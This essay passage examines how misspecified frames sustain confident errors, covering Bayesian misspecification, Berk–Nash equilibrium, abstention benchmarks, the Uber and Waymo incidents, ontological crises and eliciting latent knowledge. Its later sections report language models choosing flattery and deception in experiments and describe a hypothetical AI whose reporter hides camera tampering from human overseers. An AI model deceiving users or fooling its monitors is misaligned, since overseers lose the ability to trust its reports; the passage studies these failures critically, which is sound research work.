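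Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, define what it means for a system to implement a computation only relative to a suitable class of maps, and say the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. They think researchers can best pursue such questions by studying generalisation and prediction, which fits the experiment with new names. They also say that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, although small networks trained for specific tasks do store some information that way. This is some reason to start with linear maps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will capture everything relevant.

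Restricting the maps may not be enough either. In *Parasite Features*, a follow-up to the earlier work with several of the same authors, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps can also produce false matches. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the woman is", then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing else. A linear map can combine this neuron with the model's existing direction for singular and plural verbs. Copying the combined value from a sentence about a man to one about a woman then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

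The test has created a link that the model never uses. The follow-up used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such links in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description. Defenders of the method had answered an earlier, similar criticism by arguing that an intervention may legitimately use directions that normally have no effect on the network's output. That defence is harder to apply here because the false match joins two different concepts.

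### How much ambiguity matters

Someone could object that, by the standard used in the cholesterol example, no useful causal model would be valid. "Set LDL to 110" is also ambiguous, since a doctor could do it with a diet or a drug, and each diet allows many different meals.

But ambiguity, like a leak in an abstraction, does harm only when it affects the decision. If each unit of LDL added 2 to the risk score and each unit of HDL added 1.9, raising the total by 10 would add between 19 and 20, depending on how much of the increase was LDL. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a treatment would rarely need a more precise figure. With the original numbers, the effect ranges from −10 to +20, so she can't tell whether the treatment helps or harms. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest relaxing their exact condition because a small, slightly inaccurate model may be preferable to an accurate but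 complicated one.

Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case in which total cholesterol is a good variable. They change the probabilities so that someone with a medium total has a 30% chance of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. "Set the total to medium" can still mean two different things, but both have the same effect on heart disease. Their effects on Disease 1, which depends on HDL alone, still differ, so the abstraction is valid for a decision about heart disease but not for one about Disease 1.

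Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart without measuring LDL and HDL separately. Disease 1 is more common in people with high HDL, so it is evidence of which mix of LDL and HDL makes up a medium total. With the original probabilities, 36% of people with a medium total and Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without Disease 1. This gap suggests that total cholesterol leaves out something relevant to heart disease. With the changed probabilities, the figure is 30% in both groups. The check only works if the data include something related to the missing difference, so it would be impossible if the researchers had recorded only total cholesterol and heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines leave open whether there is a practical method for every case.

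## Why confidence survives a broken frame

Someone who noticed that Disease 1 went with a lower rate of heart disease would have a reason to doubt total cholesterol. A system's own confidence usually gives no such warning when the frame stops fitting, because the system calculates it on the assumption that the frame is right. This within-frame confidence only compares the hypotheses under consideration with one another, so it can be close to 100% even when all of them are false.

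### How more data can strengthen a false belief

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. A system starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how probable the observed data would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling hides how badly the hypotheses predicted the data as a group. If two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the data had a probability of one in a thousand under the first and one in a hundred thousand under the second, the first ends up with a probability of about 99%.

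Statisticians use the term misspecification for the condition in which none of the hypotheses is true. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions belief still ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe where it gathers, which is around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution g and a hypothesis f, this divergence is

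D(g, f) = Σ g(x) log [g(x) / f(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It measures how much worse f predicts each new observation, on average, than the truth would. A small difference in divergence between two hypotheses adds up over many observations, so the closer one eventually takes nearly all the probability.

The closest hypothesis may be good enough for the decision, but the calculation doesn't ensure that it is, because divergence only measures how well a hypothesis fits the data that reach the system. The baker's belief that demand was 70 or 80 loaves a day perfectly predicted the records in her first sales book, so her divergence was zero even though she was wrong about demand.

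A confidence interval can be narrow even when the frame is wrong. Suppose a baker sells an average of 75 loaves a day, while demand averages 90. If she treats sales as demand, a standard 95% interval for average demand runs from about 73 to 77 after 25 days, and from about 74.5 to 75.5 after 400. More records narrow the interval around 75 without moving it closer to 90.

### Near certainty about a fair coin

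Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give a simple example of confidence that comes from nothing. A system watches someone flip a fair coin, but it can only consider two hypotheses: that the coin lands heads 40% of the time, or 60%. It starts with even odds between them. A head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the 60% hypothesis, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After any number of flips, the odds are

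1.5^(heads − tails).

Suppose 10,000 flips give 5,009 heads and 4,991 tails. The split is almost even, whereas the 60% hypothesis implies around 6,000 heads. But the difference of 18 makes the odds about 1,478 to 1, so the system assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the coin favouring heads. In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, and they differ by at least 18 in about 86.5% of runs. In all those runs the system is at least this confident in one hypothesis, although the coin is fair and both hypotheses are equally wrong.

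More flips make this worse, as figures from Yang and Zhu show.

| Number of flips | Share of runs in which the system is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The typical gap between heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of flips, but the gap needed for 99% confidence stays the same. If the system sees enough flips, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal again, and the system may then become just as sure of the other hypothesis. Berk showed that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief need not settle on any of them.

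Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause similar trouble. If the system chooses between 42% and 60%, it will eventually favor 42%, which is closer to the truth. Yet after 1,000 flips, it assigns the 60% hypothesis a probability above 99% in 14.8% of runs. According to Yang and Zhu, the worse hypothesis gets this much support in more than 1% of runs for every number of flips from 36 to 11,611. The system can therefore be confident without being reliable over a wide range of sample sizes. The problem does not arise when both hypotheses err in the same direction, such as 40% and 42%.

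Yang and Zhu mention the view that whoever left out the 50% hypothesis is to blame, and for a coin the obvious remedy is to add it. They were interested in a harder case, in which biologists compare the DNA of species to infer how they are related. Each hypothesis combines a family tree with a model of how DNA changes over time. One of the trees may be right, but the models of change are all simplifications, so every combination is false. The first Bayesian analysis of this sort, on five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Probabilities of 100% later became so common that biologists usually print a probability only when it is lower. Some of these results must be wrong, because the same data can give conflicting trees under different models of change.

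Yang and Zhu tested their explanation by simulating DNA for four species that had all split from one ancestor at once, so that no two were more closely related than any others. Some positions in the DNA changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed the same rate everywhere. It compared only three trees, each of which paired the species differently. With enough data, it gave nearly 100% probability to one of the trees, but which one was random.

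They also simulated species that did have a true pairing, with very little time between the splits. With 1,000 positions, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 3.8% of the simulated datasets. With 10,000 positions, this rose to 16.6%. The analysis would find the true tree given enough data, but a biologist with 10,000 positions would have been more likely to publish a wrong tree with high confidence than one with 1,000.

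This does not prove that the same thing explains the high probabilities in real studies, and Yang and Zhu only suggest that it may be a major factor. A rival explanation is that neighbouring positions in DNA depend on each other, so the data contain less information than the analysis assumes. In that case the problem should be worst inside genes, but they cite evidence of the opposite. Allowing for a simultaneous split would remove the paradox in the simulations, but such a split may be biologically implausible, and the results would then depend heavily on its prior probability.

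### When a group of models agrees

Engineers often estimate a model's uncertainty by training a group of models, called an ensemble, and measuring how far their predictions differ. One way to build an ensemble is the bootstrap, which gives each member a random resample of the same data. In the fair coin example, if the original record has 5,009 heads, the resamples vary so much that about 57% of the members choose the 60% hypothesis and 43% choose the other. This split is a useful warning that the choice is unstable, which the 99.9% probability did not show.

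Now suppose the coin lands heads 52% of the time. In 10,000 flips there will be about 400 more heads than tails, and almost every resample will favour the 60% hypothesis. The members now agree on 60%, which is eight percentage points too high. Disagreement between members revealed the tie between the two hypotheses, but it can't reveal that both are wrong.

The reason is a simple piece of arithmetic. For any group of predictions,

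average squared error = (average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions.

Someone who doesn't know the true value can measure only the variance. Suppose the baker trains five models on different samples from her sales book, and they estimate average demand at 74, 75, 75, 75 and 76 loaves. Their average is 75 and their variance is 0.4. Average demand is actually 90, so the squared error of the average prediction is 225. The baker can calculate the 0.4 from the models' predictions, but she can't calculate the 225, which comes from the column that all five models lack.

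Standard estimates of model uncertainty measure how much a prediction would change with different training data or another training run. The models in an ensemble often disagree about cases unlike any in their training data, and detecting that disagreement is useful. But their agreement is weak evidence when they share a source of error. The pneumonia risk models all learned from records that had no column for intensive care, so if they had all agreed that asthma was protective, their agreement would have been no further evidence that it was.

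A more varied ensemble can do better. If one of the baker's models used a count of the customers who left without bread, it would disagree sharply with the others, and she would have a reason to ask why. But someone would have to suspect that those customers mattered before adding that count to a model.

### When the system's actions produce its evidence

Beliefs about the coin don't affect how it lands, but many systems act on their beliefs, and their actions affect what they see next. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents like this whose models are misspecified. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its belief, and its belief includes only the hypotheses that best fit the data its behaviour produces. Their main result is that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles in such an equilibrium, though it may never settle.

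One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, and nothing she says has any effect. An unusually good performance is therefore likely to be followed by a worse one, and an unusually bad one by a better one, which is called regression to the mean. The instructor doesn't allow for this and assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus some random variation.

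We can follow her mistake as it grows by adding a few numbers. Performances vary around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. At first she praises every performance above average and criticises every one below. Students improve by 0.8 units on average after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise, so criticism appears to have an advantage of 1.6 units.

She now has a reason to criticise students who did fairly well. Dishonesty damages her reputation, say by 1.8 times the distance between the performance and the average, so criticism seems worthwhile for any performance up to about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. Only the best performances still get praise, and they have the furthest to fall, so praise looks even more harmful than before and she becomes harsher again. The process stops when she criticises everything up to about one standard deviation above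 the average, or roughly 84% of all performances. By then criticism appears to add 0.3 and praise to take away 1.5, and both figures match her records.

At the market stall, the learner never saw what a good pitch was worth because it always made the delivery first, and more exploration would have corrected this. The instructor, however, keeps trying both praise and criticism, and the results of both keep misleading her. Esponda and Pouzo stress this difference from earlier theories, in which false beliefs survive because experimenting would mean giving up too much. The instructor could discover her mistake from her own records, since students who did well the first time do no better than others the second time. But she would have to compare the two performances without assuming that the first carries over.

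### When the evidence is there and nobody looks

*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies people who have access to all the information they need but ignore whatever is irrelevant under their model. Its main example is a patient deciding whether a cold medicine is worth buying. She tracks how often she recovers quickly with the medicine because she isn't sure, but she doesn't track the colds she has without it because she feels sure that she rarely recovers quickly from those.

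Suppose a woman recovers quickly from half her colds whether or not she takes a certain medicine, but is convinced that she would recover quickly from only 20% without it. Her careful records correctly show 50% with the medicine, so she credits it with the extra 30 percentage points. If a quick recovery is worth $50 to her, the medicine seems to be worth $15 each time, and she keeps paying $10 for something that does nothing. She could correct her mistake by counting quick recoveries from untreated colds, both her own and her friends', but she sees no reason to.

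If she had been less certain, and had wondered whether the figure without medicine was one in eight or one in four, she would have had a reason to count untreated colds and might have found that neither figure fitted. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues conclude that people who are wrong tend to stay wrong for longer when they are certain than when they are unsure. They cite an experiment in which participants made the same kind of prediction many times. Participants who received some of the true figures at the start were less likely to correct a common error than those who had to learn the figures from experience, apparently because the first group paid less attention to the results.

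Their theory also predicts that an abstraction that is too coarse is more likely to survive than one that is too fine. Someone who separates things that have the same effect, such as LDL from butter and LDL from cheese, has a reason to compare them and will eventually notice the mistake, but someone who merges things that differ has no reason to compare them. Overly coarse abstractions also tend to do more harm, because a missing distinction can reverse the decision, while an unnecessary one usually wastes only effort.

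A bagel business that the economist Steven Levitt studied seems to fit this account. The seller baked sensible quantities but set poor prices for years. A wrong forecast of sales at the current price would show up in the takings, but the seller never had to compare forecasts for other prices with anything. Levitt found the pricing mistake in the seller's own records.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that nobody ignores everything outside their model, since even people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would notice a mushroom cloud. They argue that people instead miss patterns that build up over many unremarkable events. The theory applies less obviously to machines, which can easily store every event. But a stored record only helps if something uses it, and an automated system normally uses only the variables in its frame. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues add that handing a decision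 to an algorithm may make an error harder to find. Someone who receives only the algorithm's answers may miss oddities she might have noticed by working through the data herself, and so never learn that she asked the wrong question.

Surprise is an unreliable safeguard for a similar reason. *When the Map Stops Fitting the Territory* describes a player who has learned to win a video game by collecting coins and then starts a similar game in which coins only raise the score. The coins are where the player expects them, and the player can pick them up as before. None of the player's predictions fail during the game, so only the final result shows that there was a better way to play.

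### Can this explain misbehaviour in language models?

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash equilibrium and a related, weaker concept to language models that flatter their users, invent facts or deceive. They argue that such behaviour can be a rational response to a false model of the world. If so, better rewards alone may not remove it.

In the flattery example, an agent wants approval and can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. Because these probabilities must sum to 1, the agent can't represent a user who usually likes both kinds of answer.

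Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6 and expects users to approve of only 40% of corrections, so it continues to agree. An agent that always corrects sees 80% approval, sets θ to 0.2 and continues to correct. The agent's early habits therefore determine the outcome. It ends up always agreeing if it starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time, and always correcting if it starts below that. If users instead approve of 20% of agreeing answers and 40% of corrections, the agent never settles, because low approval for either kind of answer leads it to expect high approval for the other and switch.

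Xu and colleagues prove that this agent is certain to learn honesty only if corrections win approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. An agent that estimated the two rates separately would only need corrections to win approval more often than agreement does.

The one-half boundary comes from the assumption that the two rates add up to 1. An agent that assumed they add up to 1.4, which is true of the first group of users, would learn to correct those users regardless of its early habits. The theorem therefore describes one simple kind of misspecification. Xu and colleagues call it representative, but they do not measure whether any language model merges honesty and agreement in this way.

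The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on 100 combinations of approval rates. In each run, a model chose between the two kinds of answer 50 times, with its ten most recent choices and rewards in the prompt. As the theory predicts, the models switched most often when both answers were rarely rewarded, and their behaviour varied widely from run to run when both were usually rewarded.

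A much simpler rule could produce a similar pattern, because a system that repeats whatever just earned a reward and switches after a failure will also switch often when rewards are rare and seldom when they are common. The results are therefore consistent with the proposed false belief but are only weak evidence for it. The theory also concerns what an agent learns from a very long history. The experiment couldn't test this, because it gave the models a window of only ten results and did not change their weights.

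Xu and colleagues modeled deception as a game in which honesty earns 10 points, successful deception earns 100 and detected deception loses 100. Deception has a higher expected score than honesty only if the chance of detection is below 45%. Suppose an agent can't assign detection a probability above 10%. Even if it is caught every time, its estimate only rises to 10%, and deception still seems to have an expected score of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points. If the true chance of detection is 90%, the actual expected score is −80.

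The models behaved much like this. When the prompt made them overconfident, they chose deception nearly every time, even as the chance of detection approached 100%. With a pessimistic prompt, they almost never chose it, even when detection was impossible. When the prompt allowed a middle range of beliefs, they deceived less as the chance of detection rose, but often continued after it passed 45%.

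However, the prompts supplied the limits on belief that the experiment was meant to study. A model that is told it is overconfident, and then acts overconfidently, may be following the description. This is a practical concern because a careless prompt could have the same effect in a deployed system, but the experiment doesn't establish that training leaves models with beliefs that evidence can't shift.

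Misspecification also explains less of the deception result than the work's title suggests. An agent locked into unprofitable deception must have a range of beliefs that excludes the true risk. But an agent with the middling range can still find deception justifiable even if that range includes the true risk, because it gets no evidence about the risk while it stays honest. A pessimistic agent can be quite wrong about the risk and still behave well. Xu and colleagues say that, once the true risk is above 45%, misspecification is irrelevant to which behaviours can persist. That depends on where the permitted beliefs lie in relation to the 45% threshold.

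One recommendation is to design agents that cannot hold the beliefs needed to justify unsafe actions. In the game, such an agent would be permanently pessimistic. Its designers would need to know beforehand which actions it should be pessimistic about, and its honesty would depend on a belief about detection that may be false. This deliberate misspecification would need the same scrutiny as an accidental one.

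### Questions that have no answer

A question can contain a false frame. "The baker sells loaves for $3 each. How much did she take on Monday?" implies that the answer can be worked out, but it doesn't say how many loaves she sold. A system that only looks for the most likely amount is relying on that false assumption. The right response is to decline to give an amount, which researchers call abstention, or to ask for the missing number.

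*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models on 20 datasets. Some questions had unknown answers, false premises or too little detail, and others depended on out-of-date information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is supposed to help most.

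One plausible reason is that training problems in mathematics nearly always have answers. If a model earns a reward for a correct answer and nothing for saying that a problem can't be solved, it has no incentive to abstain. The 24% figure alone can't confirm this explanation.

Some models detect the fault but continue anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) examined questions that lack a necessary fact. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much text for these questions as for well-defined ones, and the extra text did not help them identify what was missing. They often noticed the gap early but kept returning to the question and trying to guess what the user meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter answers and identified the problem quickly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize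 whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

These findings suggest that a model that answers confidently has sometimes detected that a fact is missing, but this information doesn't affect what it finally does. In those cases, better detection may not be the remedy. Claude Mythos 5 showed a more serious version of this problem when it wrote that its target might be real and carried on.

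In medicine, the danger is often a familiar pattern that points to the wrong diagnosis. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a well-practised solution keeps people from seeing a better one. *MedEinst* (2026) tests language models on cases where one piece of evidence should overturn the habitual diagnosis, and it sorts the failures of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B by how the models handled that evidence. Sometimes a model's written reasoning never mentioned the evidence, and sometimes it did but the model still chose the most likely diagnosis without seriously trying to rule that diagnosis out. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented medical mechanisms to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

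The invented mechanisms are the most worrying of these failures because a reader who sees that the model considered the evidence might trust the diagnosis more. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so the three categories describe what the models wrote better than they explain why the models failed.

*AbstentionBench* dates from June 2025 and *MedEinst* from January 2026, so neither covers models released since then, and the 24% figure in particular should not be applied to those models. A more capable model may be more likely to notice that the evidence contradicts its diagnosis, but it may also be better at explaining the contradiction away.

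## Ontology mismatch between a system, its users and the world

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car had been approaching her at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat, and its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

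### What the car took her for

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the vehicle's software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

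| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
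| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

Each time the software changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. Her successive positions could have shown her speed and direction, whatever class she was given. When the software kept one class long enough to build up some history, it used the goal for that class and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because vehicles and bicycles normally follow lanes.

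The confusion used up the time in which the car could have stopped. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet at the maximum braking its designers allowed. With 1.2 seconds left, it would have had to brake harder than the design permitted. The software then withheld braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. After that, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

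According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Classifying someone as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from that person's speed, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. This helps even when an object fits none of the classes.

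The frame was only one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

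### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for such buses but then drove on while the arm was still out.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo explains that it had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, this software determined that the car was holding up that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

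A car should make room for a school bus that is trying to pull out, but should remain stopped for one that is letting children off. The category "priority vehicle" covers both cases, so it is a poor basis for deciding what to do unless a stronger rule applies when the stop arm is out. The feature had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour. The company introduced the frame instability itself when a change to a different part of the software made the feature unsafe.

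Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated every affected car so that making way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. A year later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency says most of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after the update. It has kept the total confidential. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

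At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The question addressed the right distinction in words the worker could understand, but the answer was false.

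A system can also have the right category and still respond badly, so a bad response alone does not show that the category is missing. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### A bad fit, a bad translation and an outdated goal

The Tempe software's frame did not fit the world, but it was easy to understand. Its classes were ordinary English words, and investigators could follow its log line by line. Ontology mismatch is a separate fault that can arise between two agents, or between one agent's old and new categories, even if all the categories fit the world well enough for their purposes.

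Suppose one clinic records patients as "under 16" or "16 and over", because the dose of a medicine changes at 16. Another records them as "under 18" or "18 and over", because its patients can sign their own consent forms at 18. Each clinic records the distinction its own decision depends on. But if the first clinic refers a patient marked "16 and over", the second can't tell whether she may sign. If the second sends back a patient marked "under 18", the first can't choose the dose. This happens even though both clinics' records are accurate and their goals haven't changed.

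An agent's goal can also lose its clear meaning as the agent's picture of the world improves. Before mechanical ventilators, a patient's heartbeat, breathing and brain function all stopped within minutes of each other, so a hospital that aimed to keep patients alive did not have to specify which of these it meant. Ventilators then allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors could agree on an accurate description of this condition, but the old goal left unclear whether such a patient counted as alive.

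### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which the agent defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined and may not appear at all. It has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

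Designers can avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its observations, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

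His alternative is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, then use the old goal. Let U₀ be the utility function of the old model, and let φ(t | s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. The utility of s is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U₀(t),

where the sum runs over all the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as well as possible. The agent starts with a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The agent does the same in the opposite direction, and also checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the disagreements, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and chooses the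 maps with the smallest total. (This resembles the consistency test for causal models, but here the agent searches for the map.)

He tries it on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It then learns that there are five. The best map that de Blanc's program found was, in rounded figures:

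| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the fifth square corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which seems to be what anyone would have wanted.

A goal in the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. Suppose the programmers had told the agent to stand on the third of the four squares. Under the same map, the new fourth square has a utility of 1 and the new third square only about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is correct if the programmers wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they chose the third square from the left because it has a charging point. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, and that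 structure doesn't record why the programmers chose the square.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and lists several other limits. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and the same actions and sensors, and it takes too much computation for large models. The program also got stuck at several inferior solutions, and the map above was the best of ten runs. A search for the smallest disagreement returns a map even when the best one available is poor, so an agent using the method would need a limit on the total disagreement above which it would not trust the translation.

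### When the feature behind a goal breaks up

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for what happens when features or concepts that work in one model break down in another. For example, in a model that predates the ventilator, a working heart and a working brain always go together, so "keep as many hearts beating as possible" and "keep as many brains working as possible" give the same score in every state the model can describe. In a richer model that includes the ventilator, a heart can keep beating without a working brain, so the two goals differ.

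Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients whose hearts will stop without it. One patient's brain has already permanently stopped working, while the other patient would recover fully with the ventilator. A system that counts beating hearts ranks the two choices equally, because either one keeps one heart beating. A system that counts working brains gives the ventilator to the patient who would recover.

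Records from before ventilators fit both goals equally well, so more of them would not help the system choose. De Blanc's method might still pick one if it led to a better match between the two models. But a better match is not evidence that people wanted that goal, as in the charging point example. The system lacks information about what people value, and they may not have settled that themselves. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death. This was partly a decision about how to extend an old concept, and some people still reject it.

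Splintering does not always matter. Physicists can replace classical atoms with quantum states without making a thermostat setting ambiguous, because every reasonable translation of "20°C" applies to the same rooms. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent would face a serious problem only if it could bring about states where the possible translations gave different results, and had a reason to choose between those states. More capable systems are more likely to meet these conditions, because they can bring about states that nobody considered when setting the goal.

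### The diamond in the vault

The next problem arises even if an AI system understands the world perfectly and people know what they want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system's predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like.

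Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take a diamond and make the camera monitoring it show a picture of the diamond instead. The video would look fine, but a predictor that correctly predicted the video must have represented the tampering in some form. People would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can't provide correct answers for plans they don't understand, so they train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in complicated cases.

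Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the reporter only needs to find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the plan and the predicted video would believe.

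| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| Someone tampers with the camera clumsily, and people notice | No | "No" | "No" |
| Someone tampers with the camera so well that people can't tell | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases are all like the first three rows, where both reporters give the same answers and so earn the same score. No one can tell from the labels which reporter training has produced.

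Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and the tampering fools them in ten. The direct translator disagrees with those ten labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, because the labels record what people believed after watching the videos. Training that rewards agreement with the labels would therefore favour the human simulator.

Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But a more capable system might find a way to fool all the sensors. Christiano and colleagues do not want people's safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system can find ways to fool them, so they are looking for a training method that works even in the worst case.

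The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator gives different answers for a real diamond and a faked one, while the human simulator answers "yes" to both. However, a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by adding random variation to its answers. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras.

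None of this shows that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Their example also assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a neat network of variables and probabilities, which they admit is unrealistic. They defend the simplification by arguing that a good training method should work in this case too, and they doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier. That standard is reasonable for a method meant to give a guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often the problem would arise with ordinary training.

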